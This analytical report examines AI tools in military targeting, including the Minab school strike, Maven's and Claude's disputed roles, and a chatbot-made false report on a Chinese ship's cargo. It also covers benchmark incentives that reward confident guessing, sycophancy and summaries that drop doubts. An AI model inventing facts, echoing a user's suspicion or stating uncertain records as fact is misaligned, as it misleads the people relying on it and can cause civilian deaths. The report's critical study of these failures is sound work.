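Until 2025 the Pentagon had a staff whose job was to foresee and investigate harm to civilians. Crootof counts about 166 people hired for this work, while ProPublica, as cited by Straight Arrow News, puts the number at around 200. Former staff told ProPublica that the Trump administration had eliminated about 90 percent of the work. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and officials said those nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

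According to Bloomberg, nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Several sources report the cuts to the team, but the claim that a full team would have saved the school is an inference. The team's members would have had the same outdated record and incomplete no-strike list, but they would have been looking for civilians near the base, and public sources would have helped them. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

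### Who approved the target

Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike. The Washington Post's sources say approval usually comes from a three-star commander and can go higher for sensitive targets. Before that, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers had reviewed the site, according to The New Indian Express. It is unclear whether any of them asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the wall. According to *Провал разведки и технологий*, a summary of Bloomberg by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry said the military had been confident in its intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of overconfidence.

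Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes this was so at Minab. Hardly anyone disputes this, but human approval does not rule out a targeting error, since people also approved the Belgrade target. Approval shows who was responsible, but not how much the person knew or how far the software had shaped the choice.

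### What Maven contributed

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. The Washington Post reported the same month that Maven had suggested, located and ranked targets for the campaign. None of its sources linked Maven to the school, and one former official warned against assuming a link.

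Bloomberg's sources did make that link in September. According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven had recommended the school's site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. 72news.ru's *Сбои в работе ИИ привели к удару США по школе в Иране* reports that some had also expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that Bloomberg could not establish why. Officers had already voiced a similar worry by March, when the Wall Street Journal reported that people inside the military summed up overreliance on AI in the phrase "The computer said to do this," according to The Decoder.

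The March and September accounts are largely compatible. The March sources were mostly explaining where the false entry came from, while the September sources were explaining why it wasn't caught. They disagree on whether the technology contributed at all. The September account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the inquiry, which had a report by then, whereas the officials in March stressed that their findings were preliminary. The September sources may still be wrong about how much the software mattered, since an officer who says he expected the program to warn him is also offering an excuse.

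Palantir, which has its own interest in the matter, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. The denial of responsibility concerns who had which duties, and it may well match the contract. The claim about fault is harder to assess because the evidence is in military systems and an unpublished report. Even if that claim is true, the software could still have influenced the strike. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

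Maven's role in the error depends largely on where the warnings about old intelligence appeared. Cohen places them in critical databases, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places them in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Neither says whether someone working in Maven would have seen them. If Maven displayed the warnings, commanders had the information they needed and chose to go ahead. If Maven took in the records but left out the warnings, it removed a safeguard that a reviewer using the original database would have had. If the warnings were in another program that Maven's users seldom opened, the failure resembles the one involving the analyst's note in 2019.

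Bo (2026), a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, writes in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. But military planners, she adds, choose which datasets and settings to use. She argues that if the military fed Maven outdated data, it failed to set up the platform properly. On that reading, Palantir could be right that the software was not at fault, and the staff could be right that such software can detect old data, and wrong only in assuming that someone had switched the function on.

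### What Claude contributed

Reports conflict more sharply over the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that was then part of Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a still smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Opinio Juris cites reports that another language model, xAI's Grok, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours.

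The reports may conflict partly because they describe the same event in different words. Suppose an officer asks for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz and the model returns an entry that has been in the database for 15 years. One reporter might write that the model suggested a target, and another that it did not create one. But a model that returns entries on request has much less influence than one that proposes 1,000 sites unprompted, however reporters describe it. None of these reports shows that Claude handled the Minab record.

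Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and rank targets and to provide coordinates. He cited published reports, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), so his statement is not independent evidence. Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In its lawsuit against the administration that month, its lawyers cited the press and wrote that the military had "reportedly" used its tools in the attack. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A company whose model runs on classified military networks may be unable to see what users ask the model. The military's logs, if it kept any, could show whether anyone used Claude to find or summarise this record.

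### Would the missiles have hit the school anyway?

The table gives judgements, based on the evidence above, of how each step would have gone in two imagined cases. In one, Central Command has the same records, staff and orders but no Maven. In the other, it has Maven and several more weeks for review.

| Step | No Maven, the rest unchanged | Maven, but more time |
|---|---|---|
| The building becomes a school | No change | No change |
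| The 2019 note stays in a separate system | No change | Little change, unless someone searches for it |
| The target record stays as it was | No change | Some chance of an update before the war |
| Commanders bypass the warnings | Depends on where the warnings appeared | Less likely, because haste was the reported reason |
| The site joins the first-day list | Likely, even on a shorter list | Likely, unless a check removes it first |
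| The civilian-harm team does not look | No change | Some chance of a review, though the team is tiny |
| Reviewers approve the target | Perhaps more checks by hand, perhaps fewer | Better chance of new images and outside vetting |

Removing Maven would not have corrected the record that marked the school building as part of the Minab base. If commanders had still demanded more than 1,000 targets, staff would have had to assemble the list by hand, with even less time to check each one. If commanders had accepted fewer, the base would probably have stayed on the list because Iran's naval forces were a top target. On balance, US forces would probably have hit the school without Maven.

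Even if the strike would probably have happened without Maven, Maven could still have added a lot to the risk. For a single site with a false record, the chance of a wrong strike is the chance that planners select it multiplied by the chance that reviewers miss the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners using Maven were certain to select the site and reviewers had a 10 percent chance of catching the mistake. The risk would be 90 percent. If, without Maven, the chance of selection was 90 percent and the chance of a catch was 30 percent, the risk would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent. The strike would still be more likely than not without Maven, but Maven would have added 27 percentage points, or three-tenths of the total risk. Anyone who argues that the strike would have happened anyway should therefore say whether they mean that it was likely without Maven or that Maven did not add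 to the risk.

More time looks like the better remedy, but only if somebody had used it to ask whether the site was still military. It would have removed the reported reason for bypassing the warnings. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and a recent picture would have shown a playground. A slower schedule would therefore have improved the odds of catching the error, perhaps by a lot. But people reviewed the site several times after 2019, when no war was about to start, and still did not correct the entry. More time would also have done little for staff who believed that Maven was already checking for stale intelligence.

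The comparison treats the software and the schedule as separate. Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholars who wrote the Opinio Juris analysis, disagree. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that it amplified an existing failure. In their view, software that produces and ranks targets quickly makes a fast schedule possible, and that schedule leaves people no time to question the results they approve. They argue that doubt and legal assessment take place in the slow steps of targeting, which a manager may see as inefficient. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if high speed becomes normal, commanders and courts may come to regard less checking as all that was feasible.

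Woodcock and Dorsey's argument explains why Central Command could attempt such a list. Cooper said that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. The argument explains the Minab strike less well. Woodcock and Dorsey rely on the same press reports as everyone else, and if CNN's sources are right, the process still gave commanders a reason to stop, which they overrode. Nothing published suggests that the software led them to do so.

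Crootof blames how the Pentagon chooses targets. She wrote in April, before the reports about bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven, and much of what came out later supports her. The administration had cut the civilian-harm staff the year before, for reasons unrelated to software. She thinks people tend to defer to machines, so a human in the loop is not a solution, but that careful design can reduce most of the problems if the institution is committed to it. The 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which the Pentagon has since abandoned, included instructions to use AI for that purpose.

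Crootof agrees with Woodcock and Dorsey on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether the safeguards could last. Crootof thinks a military that kept its specialists and acted on its warnings could use much the same software responsibly. Woodcock and Dorsey doubt that militaries would keep taking this care, since they buy such software largely for its speed and scale. The bypassed warnings and staff cuts in the Minab case fit Crootof's explanation better, because people made both decisions for their own reasons. The officers who expected Maven to find stale intelligence fit Woodcock and Dorsey's explanation, because they seem to have relied on the software for a check they would otherwise have known was their job.

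## Errors the tools create: false reports, misread images and wrongly scored people

The false entry for the school in Minab was in the database before any AI tool handled it, so that strike cannot show whether the tools also add errors. Better evidence comes from chatbots that answer questions about intelligence, image models that label camera images, and programs that score how likely people are to be fighters. A fair test compares the tool's error rate with the human rate, and public figures for both exist only for image recognition.

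### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report reached commands across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept it. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Ynetnews relays CNN's account of how the error arose and spread:

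1. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals from government databases, and wrongly identified the material on board.
4. The analyst used AI again, this time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out.
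5. The military prepared to stop the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered both the chatbot's part in it and the mistake.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards an interception. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the most alarming details came from two sources, who said armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air.

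CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Its report also did not specify where the ship was going, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unclear what checks the analyst's report went through and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Nor could CNN find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, but gives no evidence that the analyst used it. The difference may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff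 wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports.

These gaps make it hard to say what went wrong inside the chatbot. TechRadar writes that the chatbot invented the cargo details, but CNN's sources said only that it misidentified the material, which could mean several things. The chatbot may have added a detail that appeared in none of its sources. It may have combined unrelated true facts, such as one ship's manifest and an intercepted conversation about another. Or it may have repeated a false claim already in a government database, in which case it inherited the error. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot and not the intelligence it drew on, so the most likely explanation is that the chatbot created the error. A record of the analyst's session, if one was kept, could settle the question.

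A false report about a Chinese cargo is not a new kind of failure, since people have made much the same mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 US intelligence reported that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the suspected chemicals. That error went further than the one in 2026 because it led to a search. Nobody can say how often analysts get cargo wrong, because most suspect ships sail on without an inspection.

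The way the false finding arose may be newer. In Belgrade, the officer who located the building could have told anyone who asked how rough the method was. In the ship case the software drew the inference, so there may have been nobody who could explain which intercept or website had led to the nuclear finding. The second use of AI then made the result look like finished analysis. Readers of a standard intelligence report assume that a trained person has weighed the sources, and they would probably have been more suspicious of the same claim in a chat window. Polished text can also hide doubts expressed in the sources, even when every sentence in it is true.

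Officials caught the error, but very late. This one case doesn't show how often such errors are caught, and similar reports on less dramatic subjects may have passed without further review. One of CNN's sources said false output of this type was not an isolated event in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Officials also told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it.

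Three Democratic senators have since asked for investigations of this case and Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The senators want professional standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies distribute. No office staffed by people has kept out every human error. A more useful inquiry would count the false statements the tools add and how many of them reviewers find.

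### Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If a fact appears thousands of times in that text, the most likely continuation is usually correct. But a rare fact, such as what one ship loaded in one port, may appear once or never, leaving many continuations that look equally plausible. The model can still produce a false one as fluently as it states a well-learned fact, an error known as a hallucination. Giving the model the relevant documents helps because it can copy from them instead of relying on memory, but it may still misread them or combine them wrongly.

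Later training can make models guess more. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, has pointed out that when a test rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, developers have a reason to build models that attempt every question. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance scores zero, the model averages 0.2 points by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model does better to admit that it does not know. Under this second rule, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

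Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Defense One (2026) cites a Princeton paper that found this tendency gives people false confidence and entrenches their existing views. Nobody has reported how the analyst phrased the question about the ship. If an analyst suspects a nuclear cargo and asks whether the manifest could fit one, the chatbot may present that suspicion as a finding.

The best-known current figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of a model's knowledge and of whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly.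 The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest guessing rates, at 4 percent and 11 percent. Other leading models guessed far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. In September it measured 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59 percent in November, so newer models do not always guess less.

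A model's overall score on the test makes it possible to work out roughly how many false answers a user would see. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *n* is that score and *h* is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the share of right answers is (*n* + *h*) / (1 + *h*). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which gives these approximate results:

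| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives almost four times as many false answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful a false answer is. For an analyst deciding whether to report nuclear components on a foreign ship, a false answer is much more harmful than no answer.

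None of these rates estimates the share of military cases with a tool-made error (*a*). AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One sample question, printed in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year a philosopher introduced a certain phrase. The questions are deliberately difficult and test what a model remembers. Jackson and colleagues distinguish their test from others that check whether a model contradicts material it has been given. Those other tests are closer to the ship case, because the analyst's chatbot had been given material. The firm's ranking also doesn't compare models with people, who misremember facts too.

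Still, two of the results matter for intelligence work. The instructions in the sample state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but many models guess anyway, so a similar line in a military tool's instructions would offer limited protection. The results also differ greatly between models, so an agency could substantially reduce the number of invented facts by considering these differences when it chooses a model. In the ship case, outsiders do not know which model the analyst used.

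A false claim could also enter the targeting process more directly. According to Military Times, the Claude model inside Maven drafted a legal justification for each strike. If such a draft contained an invented detail, it would present that detail to the reviewer as a reason to attack.

### Misread images

In a Carnegie Endowment interview about Maven's history, a speaker recalls that its founders started with image recognition because they wanted something tangible that suited the AI of the time. An image model learns from pictures in which people have marked the tanks, trucks or launchers. It then gives each box it draws on a new picture a label and a confidence score. Operators choose how high the score must be before a box appears on the screen. The method works best when new pictures resemble the training pictures, and snow, an unfamiliar camera angle or a camouflage net can each cause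 it to fail.

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures comparing Maven with human analysts. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, so the software was wrong about two and a half times as often. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Military Times gives no human figure for those conditions, so the two can't be compared there, though analysts presumably do worse in snow as well.

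These accuracy figures are old. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the public accounts of Maven from 2026 give no newer figures. The old ones show that the software once made more mistakes than the people it assisted, but not whether it still does.

The published figures for Maven and for human analysts also omit the false-alarm rate, which is how often they label something harmless as a target. This rate matters most to civilians because false alarms, unlike missed launchers, can lead to attacks on harmless buildings or vehicles. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. A model that finds 60 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles will flag 60 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so 62 percent of its flags will be wrong. Human analysts who find 84 percent of the launchers, with the same false-alarm rate, will still be wrong in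 54 percent of the cases they flag. In this example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would improve the list of targets far more than raising the detection rate from 60 to 84 percent.

Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds partly autonomous drones, recently told Military Times that automatic targeting on the battlefield captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. His estimate covers missed targets, so it doesn't measure false alarms either.

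Errors in confidence scores can be harder to notice. In 2021 the US Air Force tried an experimental targeting program that was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. An operator who believed that rating would have expected one mistake in ten and got more than seven. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test to Defense One that year, blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The program had learned from pictures of a single missile seen at a slant, and then had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. The tool still created the error, though the people who chose the training pictures were responsible for it.

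Human analysts are overconfident too. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, a drone crew followed a car for hours and mistook an aid worker for a bomber without relying on an image model's error. Misreading an image is one of the oldest errors in targeting, so an argument that AI creates a new kind of error here must rest on something other than the misreading itself.

The case that AI tools create a new kind of error could rest on how their errors cluster. The Belgrade reviews gave little protection because they shared their sources. Running the same model on an image twice gives almost no protection, because both runs have the same weaknesses. If the model fails in snow, it fails at every snow-covered site on the same morning, for every unit that uses it. Human analysts are not fully independent either, because they take the same courses and read the same reports, but they vary more than copies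 of one program do.

A mislabelled image is relatively easy to check because the picture is on the screen next to the label, and some of a model's mistakes look absurd to a person. If the picture is clear, an analyst who takes a few seconds to look properly can reject a mislabelled school bus. Mistakes are hardest to spot in poor pictures, where the model also fails most often.

### People scored as likely fighters

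Images cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group. The best-known attempt to estimate this by machine is a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on data about people the army already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the features they shared in everyone else. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, that describes a similar machine and lists useful features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave each person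 a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which a person counted as a suspected fighter, and at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people.

The system could mistake people for militants because their calls and movements resembled those of militants. These people included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had acquired a phone that once belonged to a militant. One source said that the developers had included civil defence workers among the training examples of militants, which would have made the system more likely to mark other civil defence workers.

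About two weeks into the war, the sources said, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. The army then allowed much wider use of Lavender's lists. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. That is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The true number of errors could be higher or lower, because the sample tested the system at one threshold and the sources said that the threshold changed over time. Lowering it adds people who look less like known fighters, so the error rate should rise as the list grows. The officers who checked the sample were also comparing Lavender with other Israeli intelligence, which could itself be wrong.

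One source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. At that pace, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check can catch only women wrongly marked as targets. If a quarter of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, a perfect check would remove 925 names and leave 2,775.

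The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's account depends on anonymous officers, and no outsider has inspected the system. But the officers agreed on many details, and some described their own part in the practice, which gives them little reason to exaggerate. A colonel who led AI work in Unit 8200 also described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known members of a group, in a 2023 talk that The Guardian reported the following year. He stressed that people made the decisions. The existence of such scoring therefore seems well supported, but the only evidence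 for the 10 percent and 20 second figures is the officers' testimony.

The public evidence doesn't show whether people would have made fewer errors doing the same job. Intelligence officers have always mistaken civilians for fighters, and informers have denounced neighbours over private quarrels. Abraham's sources said that before this war the army had reserved such attacks at home for senior commanders and had built the case against each by hand. They gave no error rate for that work. It may well have been below 10 percent, since officers spent far longer on each person, but it could also have been higher. If the sources are right, though, the scale changed. Even a 30 percent error rate on 100 names would put 30 people wrongly on the list, while a 10 percent error rate on 37,000 names would put 3,700 there.

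When an informer lies or a clerk confuses two men with the same name, the file contains a false statement that a careful reviewer can find. But a score built from many small resemblances can wrongly mark someone as a target even when every item in the data is true. For example, a man may have changed his phone, moved house twice and been in a group chat with a militant who is his cousin. A reviewer who checks each fact will confirm all of them. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to look for evidence that the system never used, such as what the man does all day, and that takes far longer than 20 seconds. Police and spies drew conclusions from patterns of contact long before machine learning, but they could usually name the pattern that made them suspicious, so another officer could argue that it was weak. An officer who sees only a score of 83 can't do this, because the score doesn't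 show which pattern produced it.

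## What AI summaries leave out, and why they can read as more certain

The report on the Chinese ship contained a finding that its sources apparently did not support. A language model can also mislead readers without inventing anything, if it restates a real record but leaves out the date, the uncertainties or the objections to it.

### From the file to the sentence

Tools that answer questions about stored documents usually work by retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Public accounts of Maven don't describe its version in detail, but the general method has four steps, and information can disappear at each one:

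1. The search program looks for passages that resemble the question. It can search only the databases that someone has connected to it, so a remark in any other system never enters.
2. The program ranks the passages and passes the top few to the model. If it ranks them by their similarity to the question, an old entry containing the word "barracks" will beat a newer note about a playground whenever someone asks about barracks.
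3. The model compresses the passages. Most of the words have to go, and dates, source names and objections can go with them.
4. The model turns what remains into fluent prose. "Was" may become "is", and "possible" may vanish because the sentence reads well without it.

An invented record shows how much one sentence can lose.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Building 7, at the edge of a naval compound |
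| Function | Possible barracks |
| Basis | One ground survey, March 2011 |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | New wall between building and compound. Own entrance from the street. Barracks use doubtful. |

In 2021 another analyst wrote "Children in yard. School?" on a satellite image, in a program with no link to this database.

An officer now asks what Building 7 is, and the model answers: "Building 7 is a barracks inside the naval compound." A reviewer who reads only that sentence can no longer see:

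- that the description dates from 2011
- that the record called the building only a possible barracks
- that the description rests on a single survey
- that an analyst later doubted it
- that a wall now separates the building from the compound, and that people enter it from the street.

The reviewer would not have found the 2021 remark in the full record either, so the summary is not to blame for that gap.

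This summary sentence omits the date and the 2019 note, which makes an inherited error harder to catch. It also changes "possible barracks" to "is a barracks", an error the tool introduced.

A fairer summary would read: "A single 2011 survey listed Building 7 as a possible barracks, but a 2019 note reported a new wall and doubted that use." This version has 23 words instead of nine. For a list of 1,000 sites, the extra words would take about an hour to read, so brevity is a weak reason to omit them.

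### Doubts that vanish in the rewriting

Most measurements of this loss come from science and medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. They counted changes from the patients in a study to patients in general, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. The odds of such a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of 200 abstracts as in the abstracts themselves.

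For target records, the change from past to present tense matters most. Reporting a trial in which aspirin prevented clots as "aspirin prevents clots" is usually harmless, because the drug still works as it did then. Reporting a 2011 survey as "the building is a barracks" can mislead, because the building's use may have changed since.

The models differed widely in how often their summaries drew broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary of each, 89 of the summaries by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 had one, compared with 31 of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. The Claude results are relevant because Claude was the language model in Maven at the time of the Minab strike, although the versions tested date from early 2025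 or before.

A later experiment gives less comfort. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve doubts that doctors have written down. They took 1,200 hospital documents, and a program marked 9,184 phrases in them such as "possible pneumonia". Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised each document for the next clinician. These were the results when the prompt contained no special warning:

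- The summaries mentioned 50 to 55 percent of the marked conditions.
- For 43 to 46 percent of the conditions they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty.
- They stated 38 to 42 percent as plain fact.
- They made only about 2 percent sound more doubtful than the original.

Just under a quarter of the marked phrases reached the reader with their level of certainty unchanged (the product of the first two figures). Not every omission is a fault, since a summary has to leave things out.

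These numbers are rough. About a third of the marked phrases were plain negations, such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that the program had marked 82 percent of it correctly. The program may also have counted some doubts as lost when a model had only reworded them. The experiment had no human summaries for comparison, and stronger models than these three now exist. Still, the models removed doubt far more often than they added it, and in targeting, removing doubt is more dangerous than adding it.

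The models seem better at classifying these phrases than at preserving them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort single phrases into five levels of certainty, it got 78 percent right. So models may fail to preserve the phrases because of how developers train them to write. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research finding that models tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express doubt. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones.

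AI summaries may keep formal expressions of doubt more often than informal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. US intelligence agencies have formal terms for uncertainty, set out in their Directive 203, which *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces. The directive assigns a range of probabilities to each term, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If the pattern from the videos holds for intelligence files, summaries would keep the word "likely" from a finished report more often than an analyst's remark that a site "looks like a school to me", even if the remark is more useful.

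### Notes that disagree

In the example, the 2019 note contradicts the survey. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models often smooth over conflicts between documents and give the majority view too much weight. Ten copies of the 2011 description and one note from 2019 are only two pieces of evidence, but a model that counts documents would weigh them ten to one.

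Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tested whether instructions help models convey disagreement between sources. They gave three models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions and asked for three-paragraph reports, 100 for each model and instruction. They split the reports into single claims and compared each claim with each page. About half of the claims were contested, meaning that some pages supported them and others contradicted them, which suggests that the reports had taken a side. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts hardly changed this share, which fell from 51 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. With detailed rules for handling conflicts, Qwen3's share rose from 54 to 56 percent.

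Liu and colleagues call these results suggestive, and their measure may be too harsh. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, the measure can count it as two one-sided claims, even though such a report is fair and is the kind a targeting officer needs.

### Old documents beside new ones

An outdated entry can mislead a model even when the current one is also in the database. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (*HoH*, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed. They turned these into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer, and used 10,000 of them to test search programs and language models.

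An ordinary search engine did not favour the current version: its top five results included a current document for 87 percent of the questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. When Ouyang and colleagues made the engine rank older documents lower, outdated ones still appeared for 50 percent of the questions, and the share with a current document fell to 70 percent. A general preference for recent documents can place a ten-year-old entry that is still correct below newer text that does not answer the question.

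The language models then performed poorly on the mixture of current and outdated passages, even though the prompt included the current date, each document's date and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table shows the results when Ouyang and colleagues added one outdated passage to a current passage and two irrelevant ones. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Right, without the outdated passage | Right, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
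|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

When the search found only the outdated passage, the case closest to a stale target record, the models often gave confident false answers. When it found neither version, they were more likely to respond that they did not have the answer. An outdated record can therefore be worse than no record, because it makes the model less likely to indicate uncertainty.

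These models date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, such as withdrawn medical guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly from memory. After the researchers gave it one outdated document per question, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

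The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt presented an outdated document without comment, a Llama model abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent. When the prompt instructed the models to favour the document over their training, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. For anyone building an intelligence tool, telling a model to rely on the supplied documents is an obvious defence against invented facts (the ship's nuclear cargo may have been one), but it also makes the model more likely to repeat outdated information from those documents.

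The comparison with targeting is imperfect, because a model's training data seldom covers one building in a provincial city. The model therefore starts without a correct answer and has to judge from the documents alone whether an entry still applies. Ahmed and colleagues also tested this ability, using 50 of the changes. For each one, they gave four models the same old document twice, once with the current date set before the change and once with it set after. Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

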